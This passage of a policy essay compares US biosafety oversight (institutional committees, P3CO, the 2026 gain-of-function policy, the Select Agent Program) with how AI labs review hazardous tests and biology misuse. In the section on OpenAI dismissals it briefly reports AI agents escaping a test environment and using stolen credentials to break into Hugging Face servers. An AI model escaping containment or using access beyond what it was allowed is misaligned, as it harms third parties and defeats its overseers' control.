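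How well this works depends heavily on the institution. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs* reports a national survey in which only 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, compared with 85% for the board that reviews research on human subjects. Most biosafety committees nevertheless reviewed more kinds of hazardous research than NIH required.

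Adelman became convinced that a committee can be effective if it has a committed chair and strong support from the university. He was seeking tenure when he took the job, so he had to tell senior colleagues that their work wasn't good enough while he needed senior colleagues to approve his promotion. A committee shouldn't have to depend on a chair who is willing to take that risk.

None of these studies compared accident rates at institutions with strong and weak committees. More review is also not always better. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* (Caruso, Myatt and Bierer, 2020) describes an agreement that lets one committee review a project for several institutions, because separate reviews cause delays and have not been shown to make the work safer.

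### The citizens of Cambridge

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried another approach in 1976, when Harvard was planning a laboratory for genetic research. At a packed hearing, councilmember David Clem objected that NIH would be both promoting and policing the research. The council asked for a pause and appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, eight residents who didn't work with recombinant DNA. They included a nun, a physician, a structural engineer, a philosopher and a former mayor who was in the heating-oil business.

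The board spent months questioning scientists from both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines, with some extra precautions and a city committee to oversee it. The next month the council turned these recommendations into a law that applied to everyone who did such work in Cambridge, whoever paid for it.

The laypeople on the Cambridge board could do this because they had plenty of time and only one question to decide, which was whether the city should accept a kind of research, and on what terms. They left individual experiments to people who understood them. An outside member of an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) gets a stack of technical protocols before each meeting and can't cross-examine opposing experts on every one.

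The law may also have made companies more open. In 2006 Hammond checked the 20 largest independent US biotechnology companies and found only two that had a committee registered with NIH and released its minutes. Both were based in Cambridge. But two others on his list, Biogen Idec and Vertex, were also based there and had no registered committee, so the law wasn't enough by itself.

In 2022 the city was still offering free training to residents who were about to join a biosafety committee. Sam Lipson, who chaired the city's own committee, told Undark that two people had been distributing alarming flyers about local research, and he invited them to serve. They declined, and he never heard from them again.

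### The Boston University experiment

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University reported on a coronavirus they had made to find out why the Omicron variant caused milder disease than the original strain. The new virus killed 80% of infected mice, compared with all of those given the original strain and none of those given Omicron. The university said, correctly, that its virus was therefore less dangerous than the original, and critics replied, also correctly, that it was more dangerous than the variant then in circulation.

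The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the work. But the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that funded the team, learned about the experiment from the news. One of its officials said that the scientists hadn't mentioned such work in their grant applications or progress reports, and that the institute would have wanted to discuss it first. The university answered that it had no duty to tell the institute, because the university had paid for the experiment itself and NIH grants had only helped develop the tools.

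Unlike Utah State, Boston University had been described by Undark months earlier as unusually open, because it voluntarily put all its committee's minutes online. City rules also required an independent committee to approve any research in the university's most secure laboratories. The local reviewers did their job, which was to consider whether the university could do the experiment safely. It was up to the funder to consider whether anyone should make such a virus at all, but no clear rule required anyone to ask that question.

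The July 2026 policy closes part of this gap. Institutions that receive federal money for life science must now look for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, no matter who pays for it, and report it to their main federal funder. But they only have to report privately funded work once a year, so a short experiment could be over before the funder hears of it.

### Repairs since 2025

Since June 1, 2025, institutions have had to post the minutes of their committee meetings online, and NIH publishes the members' names and roles. The University of Florida's page, *2025 Meeting Minutes* (2025), links to the minutes of two meetings a month from June to December. Anyone can now quickly look up information that took Hammond months of faxes to get.

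NIH's draft template would also limit secrecy. Institutions could remove trade secrets, home addresses and details that would directly compromise security. They couldn't remove the names of committee members or lead scientists, or of pathogens that the public can already read about elsewhere. The minutes have to give the committee's reasons but needn't identify who said what, which should make it easier for a junior member to object.

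In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a policy for research with any biohazard that could affect human health, including natural pathogens and toxins as well as engineered organisms. The policy would apply to all such laboratory research at an institution that receives any NIH money. Comments closed on October 19, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

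NIH (2026) has also published a comparison of the draft with the current rules. The main changes are:

- **Lighter review for low-risk work.** One member or a small group could approve some kinds of experiment for the whole committee. The current rules forbid this, although the older surveys found many committees doing it anyway. The template requires the minutes to list every such approval.
- **Federal approval for the most hazardous cases.** A committee would need NIH's agreement before it first relaxed the containment for pathogens in the two highest risk groups.
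- **Written assurances.** An institution would have to promise in writing to follow the policy and describe its procedures. NIH would have to approve this assurance, which would last four years.
- **Public accident reports.** Institutions would report serious incidents to NIH and deal with minor ones themselves, but would post every report on their own websites.

The last change could backfire if staff stop reporting small accidents that would embarrass their employer. But the current system has a similar problem, because Hammond's list of accidents came mostly from institutions that kept honest records, which made those institutions look worse than ones that recorded nothing. If every institution has to publish, one that reports no accidents for years will start to look suspicious.

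The July 2026 policy requires less openness about the most dangerous research. The U.S. Government encourages institutions to include local residents in their review entities of five or more members, but doesn't require it. Members cannot have a conflict of interest with the research, may have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and must check at least once a year that the scientists' safety plans still work. The policy doesn't require public minutes.

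Some secrecy makes sense, since minutes about a dangerous experiment could help someone misuse it. But the public will then know more about a routine study in mice than about work that might start a pandemic. The main protection against an inactive or compliant review entity is that the funder and a federal review body will see its assessments.

### Hazardous tests inside an AI lab

Unlike chatbot requests, an AI lab's own hazardous experiments are probably few enough for a small committee to read a written plan for each.

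OpenAI published a good example in August 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone could download and alter, it wanted to know how much harm someone could do with an altered version. Its researchers made a deliberately unsafe version and tested it in biology and hacking. The altered model was less capable than o3, an OpenAI model already in use that the company rated below its High threshold, but slightly better at biology than other downloadable models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed that the model didn't reach High in either field, and the company released gpt-oss.

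OpenAI also asked two outside organizations, METR and SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine its methods. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. This is more outside criticism than most biology experiments get before publication.

But the reviewers' task was to judge whether the study measured the danger well. OpenAI didn't describe anyone separately reviewing, before the work began, whether its staff should build the unsafe model or how they should guard it. In a biology laboratory, that review would have come first.

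A committee would probably have approved the study. Nobody can undo the release, which is a strong reason to test the worst case, and a safer test might have missed it. Outsiders could make their own altered versions after the release, so the main added danger was that someone might steal OpenAI's version or learn from its methods. The decision would be harder if the lab planned to keep the original model private. The test would then create an altered version that nobody outside the lab could make, and the lab would have to protect it for as long as it existed.

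A useful plan for such a test would fit on a few pages. It would answer these questions:

- What decision depends on the result, and could a safer test inform it just as well?
- Who can use the unsafe model, on which machines, and who checks the records of its use?
- What result would make the team stop, and whom would they tell?
- When will they delete the model, and who will confirm that they did?

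NIH's draft suggests a way to keep an AI lab's review committee from becoming a bottleneck. One qualified reviewer could approve routine tests of an existing model without its filters, as long as the model stayed on secure machines. The full committee would review any attempt to make a model as harmful as possible and any trial that gave outsiders an unprotected model.

An AI lab could also make sure that projects reach the committee, which has been one of biology's weak points. In the 1980s a researcher at Montana State University released genetically engineered organisms outdoors without telling his committee. A university can't block every experiment until it is approved, but training a large model requires the company's computers, and the lab could set them to block any job that removes a model's safeguards unless it has an approval number. Staff would still have to label their jobs honestly,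 and someone would have to check a sample of the jobs labeled as needing no approval.

Containment at an AI lab would protect against different dangers than it does at a biology lab. An unsafe model can't infect the person who works with it, but someone can secretly copy it and leave the original in place. The committee would therefore need a security specialist more than an occupational health adviser. It would also have to consider that a colleague might steal the model, a task biosafety committees were never meant to perform.

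### Who could say no

The largest AI companies already have people who review safety decisions, but most of their published procedures concern model releases. This table compares their review arrangements with a biosafety committee. OpenAI's date from 2024 and 2025, and the other companies' from 2026.

| | Members | Outsiders | Public minutes | Power to stop work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
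| Biosafety committee | At least five, mostly the institution's own scientists | At least two | Yes, since June 2025 | Covered experiments need its approval |
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, with a committee of the board above it | None in the group; some on the board committee | No | The group advises; the board committee can delay a release |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust | No, but it publishes risk reports | The two executives decide; the board and trust must also approve some releases |
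| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Not disclosed | No | It must agree before an external release |

Google's framework was more specific in February 2025, when it named three internal councils that might review the company's response to a dangerous capability. One of them, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, also evaluates research projects, so it may be the closest of these bodies to an IBC. But outsiders can't see how often it meets or whether it has ever stopped a project.

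Conflicts of interest are worse at a company than at a university. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, considers such conflicts inherent in a system that lets an institution judge its own research, although he has served on his university's committee for 20 years and thinks it works well. NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009) includes a question about how a committee handles members with a personal or financial interest in a project. Usually only one or two people at a university have such an interest, but a strict rule against it at an AI company could exclude every employee who owns shares, because a test that delays a major release could lower the share price.

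The committee therefore needs outsiders with a vote, at least one of whom understands the hazard. A lab could hire them. By 2022 three companies were together running more than 1,000 biosafety committees for paying clients, and one aimed to review a proposal within six business days. Critics fear that a company known for rejecting proposals would lose customers. The largest of these firms denies that its reviewers' pay depends on their decisions, but the firm could still lose clients over those decisions. Giving members fixed terms and barring the lab from dismissing them over a vote would help.

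Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's board committee already include people from outside management, but they are too removed from the daily work to read the plan for each test. Like the Cambridge board, they could decide which kinds of hazardous test the company may run and under what conditions. A smaller committee would then apply those conditions to individual plans.

Labs could publish minutes without revealing how to build anything dangerous. They could give the date of each meeting, the members present, the general purpose of each test, the vote and any conditions. Readers would learn whether the committee meets regularly and whether it ever rejects a test. If a test is too sensitive to mention, the lab could give the full record to a government body and publish only the number of such cases.

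## Independent review and rules that bind everyone

People who call for an independent regulator usually want reviewers who don't depend on the people they review, decisions that the public can see, and rules that bind everyone who does the work, whoever pays for it. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a biosafety committee that posts full minutes makes its decisions public, but its members still review their own colleagues. The Federal Select Agent Program covers private companies as well as universities, but only those that hold a pathogen on its list.

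US oversight of the riskiest pathogen experiments has long been weak in all these respects. The July 2026 policy is meant to make oversight more open and somewhat more independent, but it hardly extends the government's legal reach.

### NIH as funder and regulator

NIH pays for much of the country's pathogen research and also writes safety rules for it. In proposing its new biosafety policy in August 2026, NIH called itself the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. A funder has good reasons to care about safety, since an accident in a laboratory it supports would be a disaster for it too. But its staff also choose the projects and want them to succeed.

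P3CO, the 2017 framework for work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, was supposed to bring in reviewers from outside NIH. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes how it worked:

1. The agency that wanted to fund a proposal decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen.
2. If it was, the agency sent the proposal to a group of officials from across the health department.
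3. The group assessed the risks, the benefits and the laboratory's ability to work safely, and made a recommendation.
4. The agency decided whether to fund the work. It didn't have to follow the recommendation.

The group could therefore review only the proposals that NIH sent it, and it couldn't stop NIH from funding them. All three proposals it had reviewed by September 2022 came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that pays for most of this research. Two were flu projects that the government had paused in 2014, and the group approved them in 2018. It found the third acceptable with extra precautions, and NIH funded it after the scientists switched to methods that didn't involve an enhanced pathogen.

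NIH seems to have taken the group's advice seriously, adding the conditions the group had recommended to the two projects that went ahead. The larger problem was deciding which projects to send to the group. One expert told GAO that "reasonably anticipated," a phrase in the criteria, could mean more likely than not to one reader and certain to another. Health department officials agreed that the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, but NIH's infectious disease institute had written its own guidance to explain them to its staff.

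GAO judged P3CO on five criteria that it has also applied to nuclear safety: the ability to perform reviews, openness, expertise, independence and the power to enforce decisions. GAO found shortcomings in the reviews and in openness. It didn't fault the framework's independence, because the reviewers worked in a different office from the people who paid for the research. That judgment is fairly generous, since the funder chooses which cases the reviewers see.

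The best-known project that never reached the group was a grant to the EcoHealth Alliance to study the risk from bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that P3CO didn't cover the grant because nobody had shown that the viruses could infect people and NIH didn't expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to humans. NIH did see a risk after the second year's progress report described altered viruses, and it told the researchers to stop that work if the viruses crossed a set limit. This condition was sensible, but it could work only if the researchers reported promptly and accurately.

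U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* gives a harsher account of NIH's vetting in 2016. The group campaigns on this subject, but it quotes government emails it obtained. It argues that NIH scientists discussed whether part of the work, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, needed stricter scrutiny, then relied on assumptions instead of checking.

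In January 2023, the health department's inspector general concluded in a separate report on the EcoHealth grants that NIH needed to improve its oversight (Fera, 2023, *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research*). Better monitoring would have helped here even without independent reviewers, because NIH had already noticed the risk and set a limit.

### Reviews that outsiders couldn't see

The health department published the eight criteria that P3CO reviewers used, and the criteria were reasonable. For example, reviewers had to consider whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. But the department didn't publish who the reviewers were, what qualifications they had or how they applied the criteria. Even GAO couldn't tell whether the reviewers had the right expertise.

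Officials gave several reasons for withholding information about the reviews. Some staff had received threats because people thought they were involved in gain-of-function research. Proposals contain intellectual property, and reviewers speak more frankly in private. These are good reasons to withhold names and details of proposals, but they don't justify withholding everything. GAO replied that the department could describe the reviewers' expertise and explain how they applied the criteria. NIH already does something similar for the scientists who review its ordinary grants.

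Nearly three years later, the department still hadn't acted on that advice, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). GAO then recommended that the department publish key information about its reviews of pathogen research in general. Some officials told GAO they supported the idea, but the department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

A misuse team could easily publish how many of the people who write its lab's biology rules have worked in virology or biosecurity, without naming any of them. It could also use invented examples to explain how staff decide borderline cases.

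### Research outside the rules

Most US rules are conditions of federal funding, so the government often doesn't know what private laboratories are doing. In 2022, White House officials couldn't tell the Government Accountability Office how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens was privately funded.

Officials sometimes learn about a gap because someone volunteers the information. In April 2021 a research institution told the Select Agent Program that it was planning work that could enhance the Covid virus. That November, CDC put certain combinations of the Covid and SARS viruses on the list of restricted pathogens. The new entry was too narrow to cover the virus Boston University reported the following year, which combined two strains of the Covid virus.

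CDC could have listed the Covid virus itself, but then every testing laboratory would have had to report each positive sample, and vaccine developers would have needed registered laboratories and background checks. The law allowed emergency exemptions of at most 60 days, while the pandemic lasted for years. A binding rule can therefore do harm if officials cannot relax it when circumstances change.

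The government has done little to extend its reach since then. NIH's proposed biosafety policy would still cover only institutions it supports. The government acknowledges in a footnote to the July 2026 policy that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at all American organizations would take new legislation. A working group is to consider what to do about privately funded research.

### The review body in the 2026 policy

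The policy replaces the P3CO group with a single independent third-party review body for all federal agencies. Its members are to be officials and specialists in fields including microbiology, biosafety, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. The table compares the two bodies.

| | P3CO group, 2017 | Review body, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sends it cases | The funding agency | The funding agency, after the scientist and institution have assessed the project |
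| Members | Health department officials, whose names were secret | Named officials and specialists without conflicts of interest |
| Information for the public | Descriptions of the reviewed projects that received funding | A yearly report on its recommendations |
| Force of its decisions | Advice to the funding agency | Advice to the funding agency |
| Privately funded research | Not covered | Not covered, although institutions with federal life-science funding must report it |

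The 90-day limit on the new body's reviews applies only "to the extent practicable". The body can audit scientists' declarations to check whether they are keeping projects from it, which the P3CO group couldn't do. If it audited the maximum of 25% a year at random, a single false declaration would have a 25% chance of being audited, and an institution that made five would have a 76% chance of having at least one of them audited. An audit might still find nothing if the scientist left the dangerous part out of the written plan.

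Violating the policy can bring a funding ban of up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the federal False Claims Act, so a dishonest declaration could lead to a fraud case.

The body will be less independent than its name suggests. The agencies that fund the research are to set it up, and they keep the final decision. The White House makes the final decisions on how agencies carry out the policy. Members must provide their names, but the policy doesn't say that the names will be public. The policy gives scientists no right to appeal a recommendation.

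The body was due by October 18, 2026, but there seems to have been no public announcement of its creation by early December. Projects that NIH suspended in 2025 will stay suspended at least until the body exists, according to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. A promise to decide within 90 days does little for the scientists on those projects if the 90 days haven't started.

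Some members of Congress want stronger oversight. U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which Senator Rand Paul reported to the Senate in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. According to GAO, two bills introduced in March 2025 would have given an independent board the power to review high-risk projects and approve their funding. Funders could then no longer ignore the board's advice, but the board would still decide only about federal money.

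### Four principles from biology

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by the legal scholar Doni Bloomfield and eight co-authors, draws four principles from this history. They published it in February 2026 to propose rules for biological data that could teach an AI model to design dangerous pathogens:

- **Clear rules.** Reviewers should be able to apply the rules without much personal judgment, so that similar cases get the same answer.
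- **A neutral arbiter.** The people who enforce the rules should be neither hostile to scientists nor their patrons.
- **Deadlines and appeals.** Scientists should get a decision by a guaranteed date and be able to challenge it before someone neutral.
- **Coverage of all scientists.** The rules should apply whether or not the government pays for the work.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, local or regional committees would check the classification, and the board would review the most worrying experiments itself. This suits their subject because they can define risky data by checkable properties, such as virus family and amount of data. A misuse team has a harder job because the risk depends partly on the user's purpose, which the team often can't see.

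**Clear rules.** An AI lab can't publish its biology rules in full without showing attackers where the limits are, but it can describe permitted work in detail at little risk. That is enough for most scientists, who need to know which work they can rely on the model for. Anthropic's rewritten classifier rules already describe harmless uses, so Anthropic could publish a version of that part. It could also test whether the filter treats similar cases alike by sending the same harmless question in several wordings and measuring how often the decision changes.

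**A neutral arbiter.** NIH funded the scientists it reviewed, which gave it a reason to approve their work. The White House may prove biased toward restricting research, if disputes like the one over tuberculosis grants continue. An AI company's interests vary more from case to case. It makes money when customers use its model, which favors answering, but a catastrophe linked to the model could ruin it, which favors refusing. An academic with a small account may therefore get less benefit of the doubt than a drug company with a large contract, even if both ask the same question. A lab can look for this bias by comparing how it treats similar requests from large and small customers.

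**Deadlines and appeals.** The NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer requests. Scientists complain that some of the decisions are arbitrary or obscure, and they often have no way to appeal. Anthropic does consider appeals from people it bans, and it reversed about one in ten of those filed in the first half of 2026. But only about 3.5% of the banned accounts appealed, so we can't tell from these figures how many bans were mistakes. People who didn't appeal may have been guilty, or they may have opened an account elsewhere.

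A researcher whose question is blocked has less recourse. They can use a weaker model or apply for trusted access, but neither leads to a ruling on whether the block was a mistake. They also appear to have no right to appeal a blocked request or a rejected application to anyone outside the company.

Labs could offer an appeals process without being overwhelmed, since Anthropic already handles appeals against bans on a large scale. A lab could let users whose identity it has checked appeal refused biology requests, and promise a reply within five working days. Someone who didn't make the original decision would read the request and the researcher's explanation of the project. If the lab still refused, the researcher could take the case to a small outside panel that included a biosecurity specialist.

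The main danger is that an attacker could use appeals to learn how the filter works. So the lab should say which category of rule applied but not which words or details triggered it, and limit how often one person can appeal. Some honest researchers will find that answer unsatisfying, but they would still get a second person's judgment, which they don't get now.

A misuse team can apply its rules to everyone who uses its company's models, including privately funded scientists whom US biology policy doesn't cover. Those rules don't bind people who use another company's model, and only governments can set minimum rules for every AI lab.

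### Keeping decisions inside the lab

There are good arguments for leaving most misuse decisions with the company. Its staff know the model's weaknesses and can act much faster than a federal review body. They can also keep the details of their safeguards secret and limit how many people read users' conversations.

These arguments support having lab staff make the daily decisions, but the same people don't have to judge how well those decisions work. An outside auditor could take a random sample of 1,000 refused biology requests, remove the users' names and ask biologists which ones should have been answered. That would be enough to estimate the share of mistaken refusals to within about three percentage points, even if the lab had refused millions of requests. At ten minutes per request, one person could review the sample in about a month of full-time work.

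The auditor would also need to send disguised dangerous requests and count how many got through. The lab could publish both error rates without publishing its rules. This audit could be much smaller than one in biology, because it would estimate how common an error is rather than search for a few false declarations.

The case against purely internal control is strongest when a safety decision would cost the company money or embarrass it, because the people who would have to object depend on the company for their income. An auditor who needs the company's permission to see anything is also in a weak position.

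### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such cases. The company had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They worked more on the safety and monitoring of AI systems than on misuse by customers, but a misuse team has the same employer and similar reasons to talk to outside experts.

Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July, in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact.

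OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", the Associated Press reported (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but didn't say what the violations were (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

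The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

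On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press and write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argue that if the company can fire people for conduct it considered normal a month earlier, nobody there knows what is allowed. They also fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI denied that it had abandoned its commitment to safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

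The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee can break a real rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Even if OpenAI was fully justified, staff who don't know the reason may avoid outside experts to be safe.

A lab could reduce this fear by writing down what its staff may share with an outside evaluator and who can approve exceptions. A board committee could also review any dismissal of safety or misuse staff before it takes effect, and could examine evidence that the company can't publish. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies only after they had lost their jobs, so those bodies could at most reconsider the decision.

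### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, gives them 15 days to report serious incidents and protects whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028.

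Unlike most of biology's rules, these laws apply to companies that take no government money. They increase openness more than independence, because the companies still write their own frameworks and only Illinois requires outside auditors. The penalties are also mild. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that New York covers, and a far smaller share for the leading labs. By comparison, a five-year funding ban could close a university laboratory.

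None of these requirements gives a blocked researcher a right of appeal. Whistleblower protection also wouldn't easily resolve a dispute like the one at OpenAI, because the two sides disagree about whether the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

### When a rival answers

LatchBio's tests showed that AI systems differ widely in what they refuse. Someone with a dangerous question can try several systems and needs only one to answer.

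Suppose five labs each refuse 90% of dangerous requests and make their mistakes independently. An attacker who tries all five would get an answer about 41% of the time. In practice the figure would be lower, because the labs' filters will often catch the same requests. But if one of the labs refuses only 10%, the attacker will succeed at least 90% of the time, however strict the other four are.

A strict lab's refusals can still do some good when an attacker turns to a rival. The rival's model may be less capable and give a worse answer. Each company the attacker tries also has a chance to notice them, especially if labs warn each other about banned accounts.

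Rivals also make mistaken refusals less harmful, because a scientist can take the question to another company. A refusal prevents little misuse and does little damage to science when several models can answer equally well. It matters much more when one lab's model has abilities that no other model can match. A misuse team should spend most of its effort on those abilities, both to stop attackers and to give legitimate scientists quick access.

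A legal minimum for all labs would remove the advantage of being lenient. But a state or national law can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and it may not bind developers abroad. Bloomfield and colleagues see the same problem with biological data, which crosses borders easily, and conclude that their rules will work in the long run only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts similar ones.

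Governments can also regulate a step that an attacker has to take no matter which AI model gave the advice. In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Such a rule would bind DNA suppliers instead of AI labs, and it would work even if the attacker had used a downloaded model with no safeguards. It wouldn't stop someone who already had the pathogen or could make the DNA without ordering it.

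## Vetting people instead of topics

Vaccine makers have to grow dangerous pathogens, so a government can't ban everyone from keeping them, but it can restrict the work to people who pass certain checks and accept certain conditions. Trusted access applies the same idea to AI. A company can answer a virologist's question without answering a stranger who types the same words, and honest scientists get fewer refusals. How well this protects against attackers depends on how well the checks can predict what someone will do later.

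### The Select Agent Program

In 1995 a man with links to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on shipments of dangerous pathogens. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress barred several groups of people from possessing listed pathogens and toxins. A second law in 2002 required laboratories to register before they could hold any.

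CDC and APHIS, the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service, run the Federal Select Agent Program under those laws. The list has about 60 entries. To register, a laboratory must tell the government which agents it will keep, what it will do with them and who will have access. It also appoints a Responsible Official, who answers for its compliance. According to APHIS/CDC's *Application for Laboratory Registration*, this official must have the authority to act for the institution and pass a security risk assessment by the Attorney General.

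In practice the FBI does the assessment. It searches criminal, immigration and other records, and repeats the search at least every three years. Everyone else with access needs an assessment too. The law excludes, among others, people convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs and most nationals of countries the US lists as sponsors of terrorism. Inspectors also visit the laboratories, sometimes without warning.

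Records contain only what someone has already done, so since 2012, institutions that hold the most dangerous agents have also had to judge each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring them afterwards. Sandia National Laboratories' *Personnel Reliability* (2025), a template for such programs, relies heavily on supervisors, who must train their staff and promptly report concerns about them.

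### What the checks cost research

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, PNAS, 2010) looked at whether the laws had damaged research. It compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws changed. The control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and isn't on the select agent list. The study counted papers, authors and collaborations between institutions, and compared the number of papers with the research money US funders had awarded.

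Many of their findings were reassuring. After 2002 more people published on both pathogens, and the work didn't become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access. But authors entered and left the field faster than before, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much to produce.

The laws probably don't explain the whole increase. The anthrax letters brought a lot of new money for biodefense, and some of it went into buildings, equipment and vaccine development, which produce few papers. *Klebsiella* research got no comparable funding, so the control can't separate the effect of the laws from the effect of the money.

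The rules may also have discouraged work they didn't cover. International collaboration on Ebola grew, but US scientists worked less with foreign colleagues on anthrax research that didn't require live, virulent bacteria. A misuse team should likewise expect that some scientists who could pass its checks will decide applying isn't worth the trouble, and they won't appear in any count of rejected applications.

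### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI first focused on the scientist Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid a settlement of about $5.8 million. The FBI then concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had a security clearance, had spent about two decades on anthrax vaccines and had helped the investigators. He died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

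People still dispute the FBI's conclusion. The FBI relied partly on genetic tests linking the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores had come from, and GAO criticized the testing in 2014. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubt that he could have prepared the spores without anyone noticing. The FBI also had circumstantial evidence, such as late hours in the laboratory that he couldn't explain well. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists read his medical records and thought the records supported the FBI's conclusion. The panel also said that his history should have kept him from getting a clearance.

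If the FBI is right, the anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, were sent by Bruce Ivins, whose job was to protect people from anthrax. Checks on researchers were looser then than they are today, but he kept working with anthrax for about six more years under the stricter rules that the letters prompted. An inventory wouldn't have helped much either, because a thief can take a trace of bacteria and grow more.

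An AI company's records give it a better chance of catching a trusted user who turns dishonest, but only if the company keeps checking users after it approves them.

### What OpenAI checks and unlocks

Before OpenAI admits an institution to its special access program for life scientists, it considers the institution's goals and its biosafety and security controls. The models may then give more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but they still block help with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

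A separate application form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, has the most detailed conditions. Applicants have to prove who they are, where they work and that they may apply on the organization's behalf. Their research has to fit the organization's mission. The organization also confirms that it has:

- a way for staff to report misconduct, for example anonymously
- controls against insiders, such as periodic reviews of who has access and background checks "where appropriate"
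- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program.

It has to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access, and it covers OpenAI's legal costs if someone sues over a breach of the terms.

OpenAI also launched GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research, on April 16, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher among the first customers. Only US enterprise customers qualified at first, but eligible organizations worldwide could apply from September 11, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Whoever submits OpenAI's *Request access* form goes through a government ID check and provides basic information about the business.

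OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers of access that existed by November. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. Research is for work at the frontier and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of organizations. An organization with Discovery access has to pass another review to get Research access.

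These checks mostly cover organizations. The Select Agent Program has the FBI check every technician, whereas OpenAI verifies the applicant and largely lets the customer decide which employees to trust. That is reasonable at a drug company with a security department, but OpenAI can't easily tell whether a smaller customer vets its employees well.

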